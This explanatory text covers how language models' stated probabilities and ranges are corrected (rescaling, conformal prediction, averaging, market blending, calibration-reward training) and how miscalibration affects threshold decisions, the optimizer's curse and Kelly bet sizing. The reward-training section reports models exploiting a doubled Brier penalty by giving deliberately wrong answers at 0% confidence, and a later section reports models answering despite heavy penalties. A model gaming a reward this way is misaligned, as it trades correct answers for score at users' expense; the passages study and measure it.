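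These probes were trained on the model's own predictions, so a faithful probe of an overprecise model would give equally narrow ranges. A probe trained on the true values could test the perception-tunnel theory, under which the network represents more uncertainty than its written ranges express. The probe would have to outperform written ranges widened using the same training data, since otherwise the improvement could again come from the correction alone.

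## Correcting stated probabilities

A user with a record of a language model's past forecasts and their outcomes can correct its next forecast. If events that the model gave a 90% probability have happened 79% of the time, the user can treat its next 90% as 79%. Rescaling and conformal prediction build on this idea. Other methods combine several forecasts, change the prompt or retrain the model.

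### Rescaling the log-odds

The regression that measures the calibration slope can also correct the probabilities. Platt scaling replaces each stated probability p with p′, where

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a + b × ln(p/(1 − p)).

It takes four steps:

1. Collect forecasts whose outcomes are known.
2. Find the a and b that give the corrected forecasts the best log score.
3. Apply the formula with those values to new forecasts.
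4. Check the result on questions that played no part in step 2.

Suppose the fit gives a = 0 and b = 0.6. A stated probability of 0.90 is equivalent to odds of 9 to 1, or log-odds of 2.20. Multiplying the log-odds by 0.6 gives 1.32, which is equivalent to odds of 3.7 to 1 and a corrected probability of 0.79. If b is above 1, the same formula corrects hedging.

| Stated probability | Corrected with slope 0.6 | Corrected with slope 1.5 |
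| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.999 |

The intercept a moves every probability in the same direction. For example, with a = −1 and b = 1, 0.90 becomes 0.77 and 0.50 becomes 0.27. This correction suits a model whose stated probabilities are too high across the whole range.

Temperature scaling is a simpler version that divides a model's raw scores by a fitted number T. With two outcomes, this is the same as setting a = 0 and the slope b = 1/T, so a slope of 0.6 corresponds to T = 1.67. With more outcomes, the user raises each probability to the power b and divides by the sum of the results.

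Dividing by the total keeps the probabilities of all the outcomes adding up to 100%. Suppose the three outcomes of a football match have probabilities of 60%, 24% and 16%, and the slope is √3, the value Bridgewater's researchers used against hedging. Correcting each probability separately gives 67%, 12% and 5%, which add up to 84%. Correcting them together gives the favourite 77% and keeps the total at 100%. When Yuan and colleagues applied the √3 formula to GPT-5.1's forecasts one at a time, the errors in such totals grew by 28%.

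Rescaling can remove a very large calibration error. When Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates of whether its finished code was right, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.01. The error would probably be higher on new tasks, because the researchers probably fitted the correction to the same tasks they tested it on. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an average ECE of about 0.04 on 100 new tasks if all its forecasts fell in one bin.

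The corrected estimates would still be of little use in choosing which code to trust, because rescaling leaves the AUROC at 0.58, not far above chance. Because the signal is so weak, an accurate correction moves nearly every estimate close to the base rate of 35%.

### Widening ranges with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction corrects ranges, much as rescaling corrects probabilities, by measuring how far past ranges missed and widening new ones to match. Suppose a model has given an 80% range for sales in each of nine months. Each month's score is the distance from the true figure to the nearer end of the range, counted as negative if the figure fell inside the range.

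| Range | True figure | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90–110 | 104 | −6 |
| 95–115 | 121 | 6 |
| 80–100 | 97 | −3 |
| 100–120 | 88 | 12 |
| 105–125 | 113 | −8 |
| 85–105 | 109 | 4 |
| 90–110 | 119 | 9 |
| 110–130 | 128 | −2 |
| 95–115 | 72 | 23 |

Only four of the nine ranges contained the true figure. To correct the next one:

1. Sort the scores: −8, −6, −3, −2, 4, 6, 9, 12, 23.
2. Multiply the coverage wanted by the number of scores plus one, and round up. Here 0.8 × 10 = 8.
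3. Take the score in that position, which is 12.
4. Move both ends of the new range outward by that amount. A stated range of 100–120 becomes 88–132.

If the old ranges had been too wide, the chosen score would have been negative and the new range would have shrunk.

The method relies on one assumption, exchangeability, which means that the past and future questions were equally likely to come in any order. The next month's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the ten scores. It has an 8 in 10 chance of being no larger than the eighth smallest of the nine old scores, whatever the distribution of sales and however bad the model's ranges were. The assumption fails if the nine months were calm and the tenth brings a recession, or if the model's developer updated it in between.

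The guarantee also covers only the average question. Coverage of 80% could mean 95% in ordinary months and 40% in December.

Ranges with higher coverage need more past questions. With scores from only nine past questions, a 95% range would require the tenth-ranked score, which doesn't exist. A 95% range needs at least 19 past questions, and a 99% range needs at least 99.

The method worked well on Epstein and colleagues' estimation questions and most of Hobor and colleagues' statistics, but it can give ranges too wide to use. In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used nine conformal methods to turn GPT-4o mini's ratings of texts into ranges for the human rating. On 1,600 news summaries, one method's ranges for factual consistency were 0.69 points wide and contained 90.9% of the human ratings.

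The results were much worse on a set of about 200 reasoning problems, where five of the seven methods built for continuous scores fell short of 90% coverage, one of them reaching only 73%. The two that exceeded 90% gave ranges about 3.5 and 3.9 points wide on a scale from 1 to 5, so they ruled out very little. Some of the methods probably broke a condition of the coverage guarantee, for instance by using the same answers to build the ranges and to measure the misses. Small samples can't explain the low coverage, since the guarantee holds for any sample size and these figures are averages over 30 random splits.

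### Averaging several runs

Averaging requires no record of past forecasts. For forecasts p₁, …, p_K of an event with outcome y, and their average p̄,

(p̄ − y)² = average of (p_k − y)² − variance of the p_k.

If two runs give 0.9 and 0.5 and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.25, an average of 0.13. The averaged forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09. The difference of 0.04 is the variance of the two forecasts, and it would be the same if the event hadn't happened. The averaged forecast therefore never scores worse than the runs do on average, though it can score worse than the best run.

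Yuan and colleagues found that averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 lowered its Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142 and reduced the errors in the totals of related forecasts by 42%. On 1,610 prediction-market questions, Alur and colleagues got most of the benefit from the first five runs. The median did as well as the mean, but asking a language model to pick the best of ten forecasts did worse (0.1191 against 0.1140 on their ForecastBench questions).

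Some forecasters average the log-odds instead, which keeps the result more extreme. For forecasts of 60% and 99%, the ordinary average is 80% and the log-odds average is 92%. Murphy found a small advantage for log-odds, partly because failed runs, which his system recorded as 50%, affect the average less. If four runs give 95% and one fails, the ordinary average drops to 86% and the log-odds average to 91%. But the formula above doesn't apply to log-odds, so an improvement isn't guaranteed.

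Averaging can't remove an error that all the forecasts share. For 87% of Kaddour and colleagues' programming tasks, the three models agreed before work began on whether the agent was more likely to succeed or fail. They were right on only 13% of those tasks. Averaging calibrated forecasts can also produce an underconfident one, so any rescaling should be done after averaging.

### Blending with a market price

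A language model's forecast can improve on a market price even when the model is the worse forecaster. Let g be the market's probability, f the model's and y the outcome. A blend that gives the model a weight w is g + w(f − g), and its expected Brier score is lowest when

w = −E[(f − g)(g − y)] / E[(f − g)²].

The weight is positive if the model tends to be above the market when the market is too low, and below it when the market is too high. The blend then improves on the market's score by w² × E[(f − g)²].

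In Alur and colleagues' test on the 1,610 market questions, the market scored 0.111 and their system 0.126. A blend of the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, did best at 0.106. If the market's forecast was 70% and the system's was 55%, the blend's would be 65%. The scores imply that the two forecasts typically differed by about 21 percentage points, so the system was not just copying the market. On the easier market questions in ForecastBench, the system scored 0.075, the market 0.097 and the blend 0.079, slightly worse than the system alone.

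*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) tested blending on 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. It used four open models without web search.

| Forecast | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Best single language model | 0.0946 |
| Fitted combination of the four models | 0.0873 |
| Existing forecast, recalibrated | 0.0757 |
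| Existing forecast blended with the models | 0.0732 |

Blending the models' answers with the existing forecast gave a 3.35% improvement over that forecast alone. Since the existing forecast had already been recalibrated, most of the gain probably came from information in the models' answers. The gain was clear on questions from Manifold, a play-money market, but nearly zero on those from Polymarket, where people bet real money. The average weight on the models fell from 0.20 for the questions with the fewest traders or forecasters to 0.03 for those with the most. On 1,173 later questions, the improvement was similar in size but could have been due to chance.

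Tiwari and colleagues also found that showing the models the existing forecast roughly halved the benefit of blending. Including a market price in the prompt can make a model's own forecast safer, as it did for Kimi K2.5, but someone who plans to blend the two should get the model's forecast without showing it the price.

### Asking for reasons to doubt

Changing the prompt is the easiest correction to try. Kaddour and colleagues prompted models to look for bugs in the finished code before estimating its chance of being right. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. In one case, a model had given an 85% chance of success to a plausible one-line fix that in fact failed. When prompted to look for problems, it found that a later step would discard the new field, and lowered its estimate to 25%.

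A prompt like this could help by making the model find real faults, or only by making it lower all its estimates. Comparing how much the estimates fell for good and bad code would show which happened.

| Model | Fall for code that worked | Fall for code that failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |

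For GPT-5.2-Codex, the prompt corrected the estimates no better than subtracting about 11 points would have, and Platt scaling corrected them better. The other two models seem to have found real faults, though with 100 tasks neither difference was statistically significant. Searching for bugs also raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

On forecasting questions, similar prompts have had very little effect. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, compared 38 prompts on 100 questions with four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Brier score did not change significantly when the prompt asked for self-criticism, asked for a "premortem" (imagining that the forecast has failed and explaining why), or warned against overconfidence. Forecasts made with the warning were no more cautious, averaging 13.7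 points from 50% compared with 13.4 without it.

The models may have had little overconfidence to remove. They had no news search, their Brier scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, and most of their forecasts were already close to 50%. Prompts that moved forecasts further from 50% reduced accuracy more. Asking for Bayesian reasoning, in which the forecaster starts from a prior probability and updates it with evidence, moved the average forecast to 19.9 points from 50% and worsened the Brier score by 0.030.

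### Training with a scoring rule as the reward

The reward z − (c − z)² from the previous section subtracts a Brier penalty on the stated confidence c from the usual reward z, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer with a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − p) + (c − p)²] = p² − (c − p)².

If a model's stated confidence c equals its probability p of being right, its expected score is p². This increases with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

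*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward from a choice between answering and passing. Suppose a right answer earns 2(1 − t), a wrong one loses 2t and a pass earns nothing. Answering then has a positive average reward only if the chance of being right is above t. A model that states confidence c in effect answers at every t below c and passes at the rest. Averaging over t from 0 to 1 gives 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is the reward above. The average reward is highest when c equals the true chance of being right, because a higher c adds answers that lose on average and a lower c leaves out answers that gain.

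Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often be unsure. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other datasets.

| Training | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
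| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, plus a second model trained to predict errors | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Accuracy on HotpotQA hardly changed, at 62.1% with the penalty and 63.0% without it. Unlike rescaling, this training also improved the ranking of answers. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) likewise found that calibration training did more than lower confidence for all answers. Most of the remaining wrong answers had a stated confidence of 50% or less.

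The two parts of the reward have to be balanced carefully, because with the Brier penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small Qwen model with only the Brier penalty, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on every dataset.

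Doubling the penalty creates a subtler problem. The expected reward for an honest answer becomes p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero, so it is the better choice on any question the model would probably get wrong. Tan and colleagues saw this on a version of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed:

| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
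| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| With Brier penalty | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| With double Brier penalty | 53% | 23% | 10% |

The double penalty also reduced accuracy to nearly zero on one set of mathematics problems but did no visible harm on another, so models don't always exploit the loophole.

Rewards can also favour caution without encouraging dishonesty. Tan and colleagues tested a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated probability. A model still maximises its expected reward by stating the true probability, but if that is 70%, stating 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.130 and stating 50% lowers it by only 0.047. Models trained with rewards of this kind generally ended up less confident than models trained with rewards that penalise underconfidence more than overconfidence. All of these experiments used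 models with at most a few billion parameters, and the results may differ for much larger ones.

### When a correction stops working

Every fitted correction relies on new questions resembling the ones it was fitted to. Damani and colleagues' model had an expected calibration error of 0.03 on the kind of question it was trained on and 0.21 on other kinds. The √3 multiplier that improved Bridgewater's forecasts in 2025 made GPT-5.1's worse in 2026.

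More flexible corrections seem to transfer less well. Alur and colleagues compared three corrections on the same ForecastBench questions, where uncorrected forecasts scored 0.1140. They fitted each correction first on other ForecastBench questions, then on an older collection of forecasting questions.

| Correction | Brier score, fitted on the same set | Brier score, fitted on the older set |
| --- | --- | --- |
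| Platt scaling | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight line | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

When fitted on the older questions, isotonic regression, which can follow any rising curve, lost most of its gain, and Platt scaling lost about half. The straight line kept most of its gain, but that gain was small.

A single correction can also fail to fix opposite errors in different groups of questions. Murphy found that his system tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a database of economic and other statistics. He added a separate intercept for each source, which raised the gain for Kimi K2.5 from 0.72 to 0.98 points on a 100-point scale. These intercepts can shift all of a source's forecasts up or down, but they can't make one source's forecasts more extreme while making another's less extreme. His test may also overstate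 the gains from both corrections, because forecasts of the same question for other dates could remain in the data used for fitting.

Separate corrections need enough data in each group. Tiwari and colleagues dealt with this in their blending weights by mixing each source's own estimate with the overall one. The source's own estimate gets a share of n/(n + 50), where n is its number of resolved questions, so the share is a sixth after 10 questions, half after 50 and four fifths after 200. The same approach would work for calibration slopes.

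Logical links between forecasts can also help correct them. Yuan and colleagues generated related questions for each forecast, such as whether a candidate would win by at least 1% or at least 5%. They then trained a small model to revise GPT-5.1's probabilities using GPT-5.1's written reasoning on all the questions. The Brier score fell from 0.152 to 0.138, a larger improvement than averaging ten runs gave. Without the written reasoning, the improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%, so most of it came from reconsidering the evidence rather than from making the probabilities consistent.

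Probabilities near 0 or 1 are the hardest to correct. Detecting that events at a stated 99% really happen 97% of the time takes roughly 290 such forecasts. Detecting that events at a stated 99.9% happen 99.7% of the time takes about 2,900. In practice, the fit depends mostly on less extreme forecasts and assumes that the same slope holds in the tails. A small error in the slope can then double the corrected chance that an event won't happen. For a stated 99.9%, that chance is 0.8% with a slope of 0.7 and 1.6% with a slope of 0.6.

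A stated 100% has infinite log-odds, so the user has to cap it before rescaling. With a slope of 0.6, a cap of 99% gives a corrected probability of 94%, and a cap of 99.9% gives 98.4%. For a model that states 100% as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro does, the choice of cap would determine most of the corrected probabilities. Such large uncertainty about extreme probabilities is one reason cautious bettors stake only a fraction of the amount a formula recommends.

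## Decisions that rest on a threshold or an expected value

An overconfident probability does harm only if it changes a decision, and whether it does depends on how the probability is used. An inspector with time to visit ten buildings can pick the ten with the highest stated risk, which requires only that the probabilities be in the right order. An inspector who must close every building with more than a 5% risk of collapse needs the probabilities themselves to be accurate. If a model's overconfidence moves all its probabilities too far from 50% without changing their order, the list of ten stays the same, but some dangerous buildings may stay open because their stated risk is no longer above 5%.

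### When the order is enough

Badly calibrated probabilities can still be useful for ranking options. ChatGPT's estimated probabilities of settling open conjectures were about six times too high on average, but Khaitan and colleagues found that they helped to pick out the more promising problems.

The order stays correct only if the distortion is the same for every case. Suppose a model states 10% for factories with a true risk of 6%, and 8% for houses with a true risk of 8%. The inspector would visit the factories first, even though the houses have the higher risk. Ties are also a problem, because the inspector can't use the estimates to choose ten buildings from forty that all have a stated risk of 95%.

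The inspector also can't decide how many buildings to visit from their order alone. If each visit costs money, the tenth is worth making only if that building's risk is high enough, and the inspector needs the probability itself to judge that.

### A threshold of five to one

Suppose that acting on a prediction gains 1 if it is right and costs 5 if it is wrong, while doing nothing gains 0. If the true chance of being right is p, acting gains on average

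p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5,

which is positive only when p is above 5/6, or 0.833. At a stated probability of 0.9, acting appears to gain 0.4. If the true chance is 0.7, it loses 0.8.

The same 20-point error is harmless when the stated and true probabilities are on the same side of the threshold. With a stated 0.8 and a true 0.6, doing nothing is correct under both probabilities. A small error that crosses the threshold causes a wrong decision, but the average loss is small. Acting on a stated 0.84 when the true probability is 0.82 loses only 0.08 on average.

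The table uses the earlier invented sets of confidence numbers for a hundred answers, of which 70 are right. It shows how much the total gain from acting on every answer whose stated confidence meets the threshold depends on where that threshold is set.

| Confidence given | A wrong action costs 5 (act above 0.833) | A wrong action costs 3 (act above 0.75) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 on all 100 | 0 | 0 |
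| 0.9 on 60 answers (54 right), 0.4 on the other 40 (16 right) | 24 | 36 |
| 0.99 on the same 60, 0.8 on the same 40 | 24 | −20 |

When the penalty for a mistake is 5, the overconfident numbers do as well as the calibrated ones because they lead to action on the same 60 answers. When the penalty is 3, a stated 0.8 is high enough to act on, and acting on the 40 weaker answers turns the gain into a loss. The numbers in the first row never lead to action.

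Someone who knows the distortion can move the threshold instead of correcting every probability. If the calibration slope is 0.6 and the intercept is 0, a stated probability of 0.936 corresponds to a true chance of 0.833, so a threshold of 0.833 on the true chance becomes a threshold of 0.936 on the stated probability.

### Calibration error and the cost of decisions

In this example, an error in a stated probability increases the expected loss only if the threshold lies between the stated and the true probability. The increase is then six times the distance from the true probability to the threshold. Miscalibration therefore can't add more than six times the expected calibration error (ECE) to the average loss per case, provided that the ECE is calculated with a separate bin for each stated probability.

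*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) calls expected calibration error (ECE) a loose upper bound on what a decision-maker can lose. The actual loss is usually much lower. Suppose acting on an answer gains 1 if it is right and loses 5 if it is wrong, and not acting gains nothing. A model states 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95% equally often, and the true chances are all 5 points lower. The two payoffs differ by 6, so the bound is 6 × 0.05 = 0.30 per case. Only the 85% forecasts lead to a wrong decision. Acting on them loses 0.20 each on average, and they are a fifth of all cases, so the average loss is 0.04 per case.

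*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024), by Hu and Wu, proposes a tighter measure called calibration decision loss, which is the most anyone could lose by trusting the probabilities, across all decisions whose payoffs stay within a fixed range. In one of their examples, events given a probability of 0.4 happen 20% of the time, and events given 0.6 happen 80% of the time. Someone who acts when the stated probability is above 50% loses nothing, but someone who requires more than 70% never acts and so misses every opportunity that had an 80% chance.

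A measure that pools similar forecasts can also understate how much miscalibration harms decisions. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) attributes this to the way decisions change abruptly at a threshold. For example, suppose a model states 49.9% for events that always happen and 50.1% for an equal number that never do. If all these forecasts are pooled in one bin, the measured error is zero, yet someone who acts above 50% acts only on the events that never happen. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) looks for measures that limit this harm for every possible decision and that a researcher can estimate from a modest sample.

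### Five wins in a row

Errors in probability estimates grow when a decision depends on several events all happening. A team with a 65% chance of winning each of five knockout matches has a 0.65⁵, or 11.6%, chance of winning the title. If a model's estimate is 75% for each match, the estimated chance of winning the title is 23.7%, about twice the correct figure.

Suppose a shop can print champions' shirts in advance, earning $100,000 if the team wins the title and losing $20,000 if it doesn't. Printing is profitable on average if the chance of a title is above 16.7%. At an estimated chance of 23.7%, printing appears to earn about $8,500 on average, but at the true chance of 11.6% it loses about $6,100.

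Plans with many steps are even more sensitive to errors in the estimated probabilities. If each of 20 steps is estimated to have a 99% chance of success, the estimate for the whole plan is 82%. If the true chance is 97% per step, the plan has a 54% chance of success, even though an error of 2 percentage points per step would be hard to notice.

Underestimated variance has the opposite effect, making the estimated chance of the title too low. If 65% is the best estimate of the team's chance in each match, with a standard deviation of 8 points, the chance of five wins is about 13.4%, not the 11.6% obtained by treating 65% as exact. The chance of five wins rises more if the team's chance in each match is 8 points higher than estimated than it falls if that chance is 8 points lower.

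### The optimizer's curse

When a decision-maker picks the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate tends to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens even when each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero.

Suppose ten projects each have a 60% chance of success, and a model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 75%. Someone who picks that project will therefore overestimate its chance of success by about 15 points on average, even though the model has no general tendency to overestimate.

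Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof:

1. The chosen option has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option.
2. Its true value is no higher than that of the truly best option.
3. So the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate does.
4. The best option's error averages zero, so the chosen option's error averages zero or more.

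The disappointment grows with the number of options. If all the options are equally good, it averages 0.56 standard deviations of the error with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. It shrinks when the options differ in true value, because the best option then usually has the highest estimate. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54. (The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.) Errors shared by all the estimates don't contribute, since they raise or lower every estimate together.

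Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards what is typical for options of that kind. If true values have a mean of m and a standard deviation of s, and the estimate's error has a standard deviation of e, the corrected value is

m + w × (estimate − m), where w = s²/(s² + e²).

For example, suppose the true values of ten projects vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 20. The highest estimate will average about 134. The weight w is 10²/(10² + 20²) = 0.2, so the corrected value is about 107, which is the chosen project's average true value.

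This remedy fails if the model understates its own uncertainty, because w then comes out too large:

| Standard deviation the model states for its error | Weight | Corrected value of the chosen project | Average true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 (correct) | 0.2 | 107 | 107 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 117 | 107 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 128 | 107 |

Understated variance can also change which option a user chooses. Suppose project A has an estimate of 130 with an error of 20, and project B has an estimate of 115 with an error of 5. The corrected values are 106 and 112, so B is better. If the model understates A's error as 5, A's corrected value becomes 124, and the user picks the worse project.

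Calibrated probabilities need no further shrinking if the options are independent. An option with a calibrated 75% chance of success still has that chance when someone chose it because its probability was the highest on the list.

Ben-Haim objects that the remedy requires a typical value and spread, which the user has to get from somewhere. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a similar paper, notes that both papers used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate these figures from the options themselves. Ben-Haim suggests choosing the option that could withstand the largest error in its estimate and still be good enough, which requires no typical value. But this method has to measure the error in each estimate against some scale, so an overprecise model would distort this method's results too.

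### Rare and costly outcomes

An error of less than one percentage point can change a decision when the outcome is rare and expensive. Suppose a failure would cost $1,000,000 and a $5,000 precaution would prevent it. At a stated probability of 0.1%, the expected loss is $1,000, so the precaution appears to cost more than it saves. If the true probability is 1%, the expected loss is $10,000, and skipping the precaution costs $5,000 more on average than paying for it.

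This mistake has little effect on the usual scores, adding 0.00008 to the expected Brier score and 0.009 to the ECE. Rounding alone could cause it, since a model that writes only whole percentages has to report 0.1% as 0% or 1%. Stating 0% is worse, because it implies that no precaution is worth any money.

A record of about 300 past cases would reveal this error 80% of the time, but the number needed rises as outcomes get rarer.

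### Models that decide whether to answer

A language model can also make the decision itself. In several experiments, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and passing earns nothing. Answering has a higher expected score than passing if the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

Barkan and colleagues offered models programming contracts that worked this way, with $1 for success and a $1 penalty for failure. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated probabilities, but their overconfidence still led to poor decisions. With experience, Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, accepting only about half the time by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. Its stated probabilities fell only a little, but it became more cautious about risk, which made up for some of its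 overconfidence. GPT-4.1's profit stayed near zero.

Models behaved much less sensibly in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The ten models tested kept answering almost every question despite penalties of up to 100 points for wrong answers, and telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. The researchers then made the decisions themselves by applying the right threshold to the models' stated confidence. The table shows some of the scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more and scaled by the size of the penalty.

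| Model | Model decides | Threshold applied to stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning | −0.610 | −0.033 |

Applying the threshold helped all ten models, but all ten still scored below zero, the score for always passing. With calibrated confidence, the threshold would have produced a score of zero or better on average. The models therefore didn't act on their stated confidence, and that confidence was also too high to act on safely.

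Larger models respond to the stakes at least somewhat when the prompt states the threshold. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. All four declined to answer more often as the threshold rose. They scored above zero when the penalty for a wrong answer was 1, but below zero when it was 3 or 9. All four scored better when they answered each question twice and declined if the two answers disagreed.

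Abstaining more often doesn't prove that a model is following the threshold, because the wording of the prompt can have a far larger effect than the threshold does. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models with and without an extra line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often they abstained.

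| Prompt | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line increased the rate of passing by about 70 percentage points, while raising the threshold from 50% to 90% slightly reduced that rate. The threshold also had little effect when Moon told the models the probability that their answer was right. These models have at most 8 billion parameters. Two larger models, with about 14 billion, did respond to a supplied probability, but they hardly adjusted how often they passed on their own questions.

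In *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 mini was just as insensitive to penalties. A right answer earned 1 point and passing earned 0.4. When a wrong answer lost 1 point, answering was worthwhile only above 70% confidence, and the model answered 68% of the questions. When a wrong answer lost 100 points, answering was worthwhile only above 99.4% confidence, and the model answered 69%. Raising the reward for passing had more effect, but even when passing earned 40 points and a right answer still earned 1, the published error rates imply that the model answered about 43% of the questions.

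Confidence seems to influence which questions a model abstains on. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models it tested. The conflicting results would be consistent if models use their confidence to rank questions but don't compare it properly with the threshold. In earlier work that Moon cites, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to use a threshold of only 10%.

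A program outside the model can apply the threshold reliably, but it needs probabilities that are accurate for the questions being asked. Moon recalibrated the models' estimates using a general trivia test, then applied the same recalibration to PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. At a threshold of 75%, the program answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than it would have by passing on every question.

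### Calibration among the cases that trigger the action

Despite that failure, average calibration can still support good decisions. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and being without it in the rain is a loss of 0.9, so it is worth carrying when the chance of rain is at least 10%. If the forecasts are calibrated, this is the best rule for someone who knows only the forecast, even if a better forecaster could have given more informative forecasts. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) adds that calibration lets the decision-maker work out the average loss in advance.

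This argument holds only if forecasts are calibrated at each stated probability, not just if average confidence matches average accuracy. It also holds only if people act on the forecast alone, but something else often triggers the action.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of 1,000 diagnoses, and 900 are right. 800 of the diagnoses are routine, with 760 right, and 200 are unusual, with 140 right. If acting on a right diagnosis gains 1 and acting on a wrong one loses 5, acting on all 1,000 gains 900 − 500 = 400, exactly as the stated probability implies. But a doctor who asks the model only about unusual patients gets diagnoses that are right 70% of the time, and loses an average of 0.8 per patient by acting on them. A bettor who acts only when the model disagrees with the market runs the same risk, because a large disagreement often means that the model is wrong.

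Gopalan and Hu describe a stronger standard, multicalibration, which requires the probabilities to be calibrated within each of many groups as well as overall. Someone has to choose the groups, and each needs enough cases to check. Checking calibration for a single decision is easier because the only group that matters is the cases that would trigger the action. In the medical example, about 24 unusual cases with known outcomes would usually be enough to detect that the true rate was 70% when the model stated 90%.

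## Sizing bets with misjudged odds

A wrong probability harms a yes/no decision only if the error moves it across the decision threshold. But the right bet size depends on the exact probability, so any error leads to the wrong stake. A bettor who trusts an overconfident model can stake too much and lose nearly everything, even if every bet has positive expected value.

### The Kelly rule

Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack, Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, explains the problem of stake size with a coin that favours the gambler. Staking everything on each toss maximises expected capital, but the gambler loses it all on the first losing toss. Always making the smallest possible bet minimises the chance of going broke, but also minimises the expected gain. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, found the stake in between that makes capital grow fastest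 in the long run.

Let p be the chance of winning, b the profit on each dollar staked if the bet wins, and f the fraction of capital staked. A win multiplies the capital by 1 + bf, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After n bets with W wins, the gambler has

(1 + bf)^W × (1 − f)^(n − W)

times the starting capital. Taking the logarithm and dividing by n gives the average growth per bet. Over many bets W/n approaches p, so the growth approaches

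g(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

At the best stake the derivative is zero, which means that pb/(1 + bf) = (1 − p)/(1 − f). Solving for f gives the Kelly rule:

f* = [bp − (1 − p)]/b.

If f* is negative, the gambler shouldn't bet.

If a coin wins 53% of the time and pays even money (b = 1), the best stake is 0.53 − 0.47 = 6% of capital. Thorp calculates that the capital then grows by about 0.18% a toss and doubles in about 385 tosses. With stakes above about 12%, the capital shrinks towards zero, even though every toss still favours the gambler.

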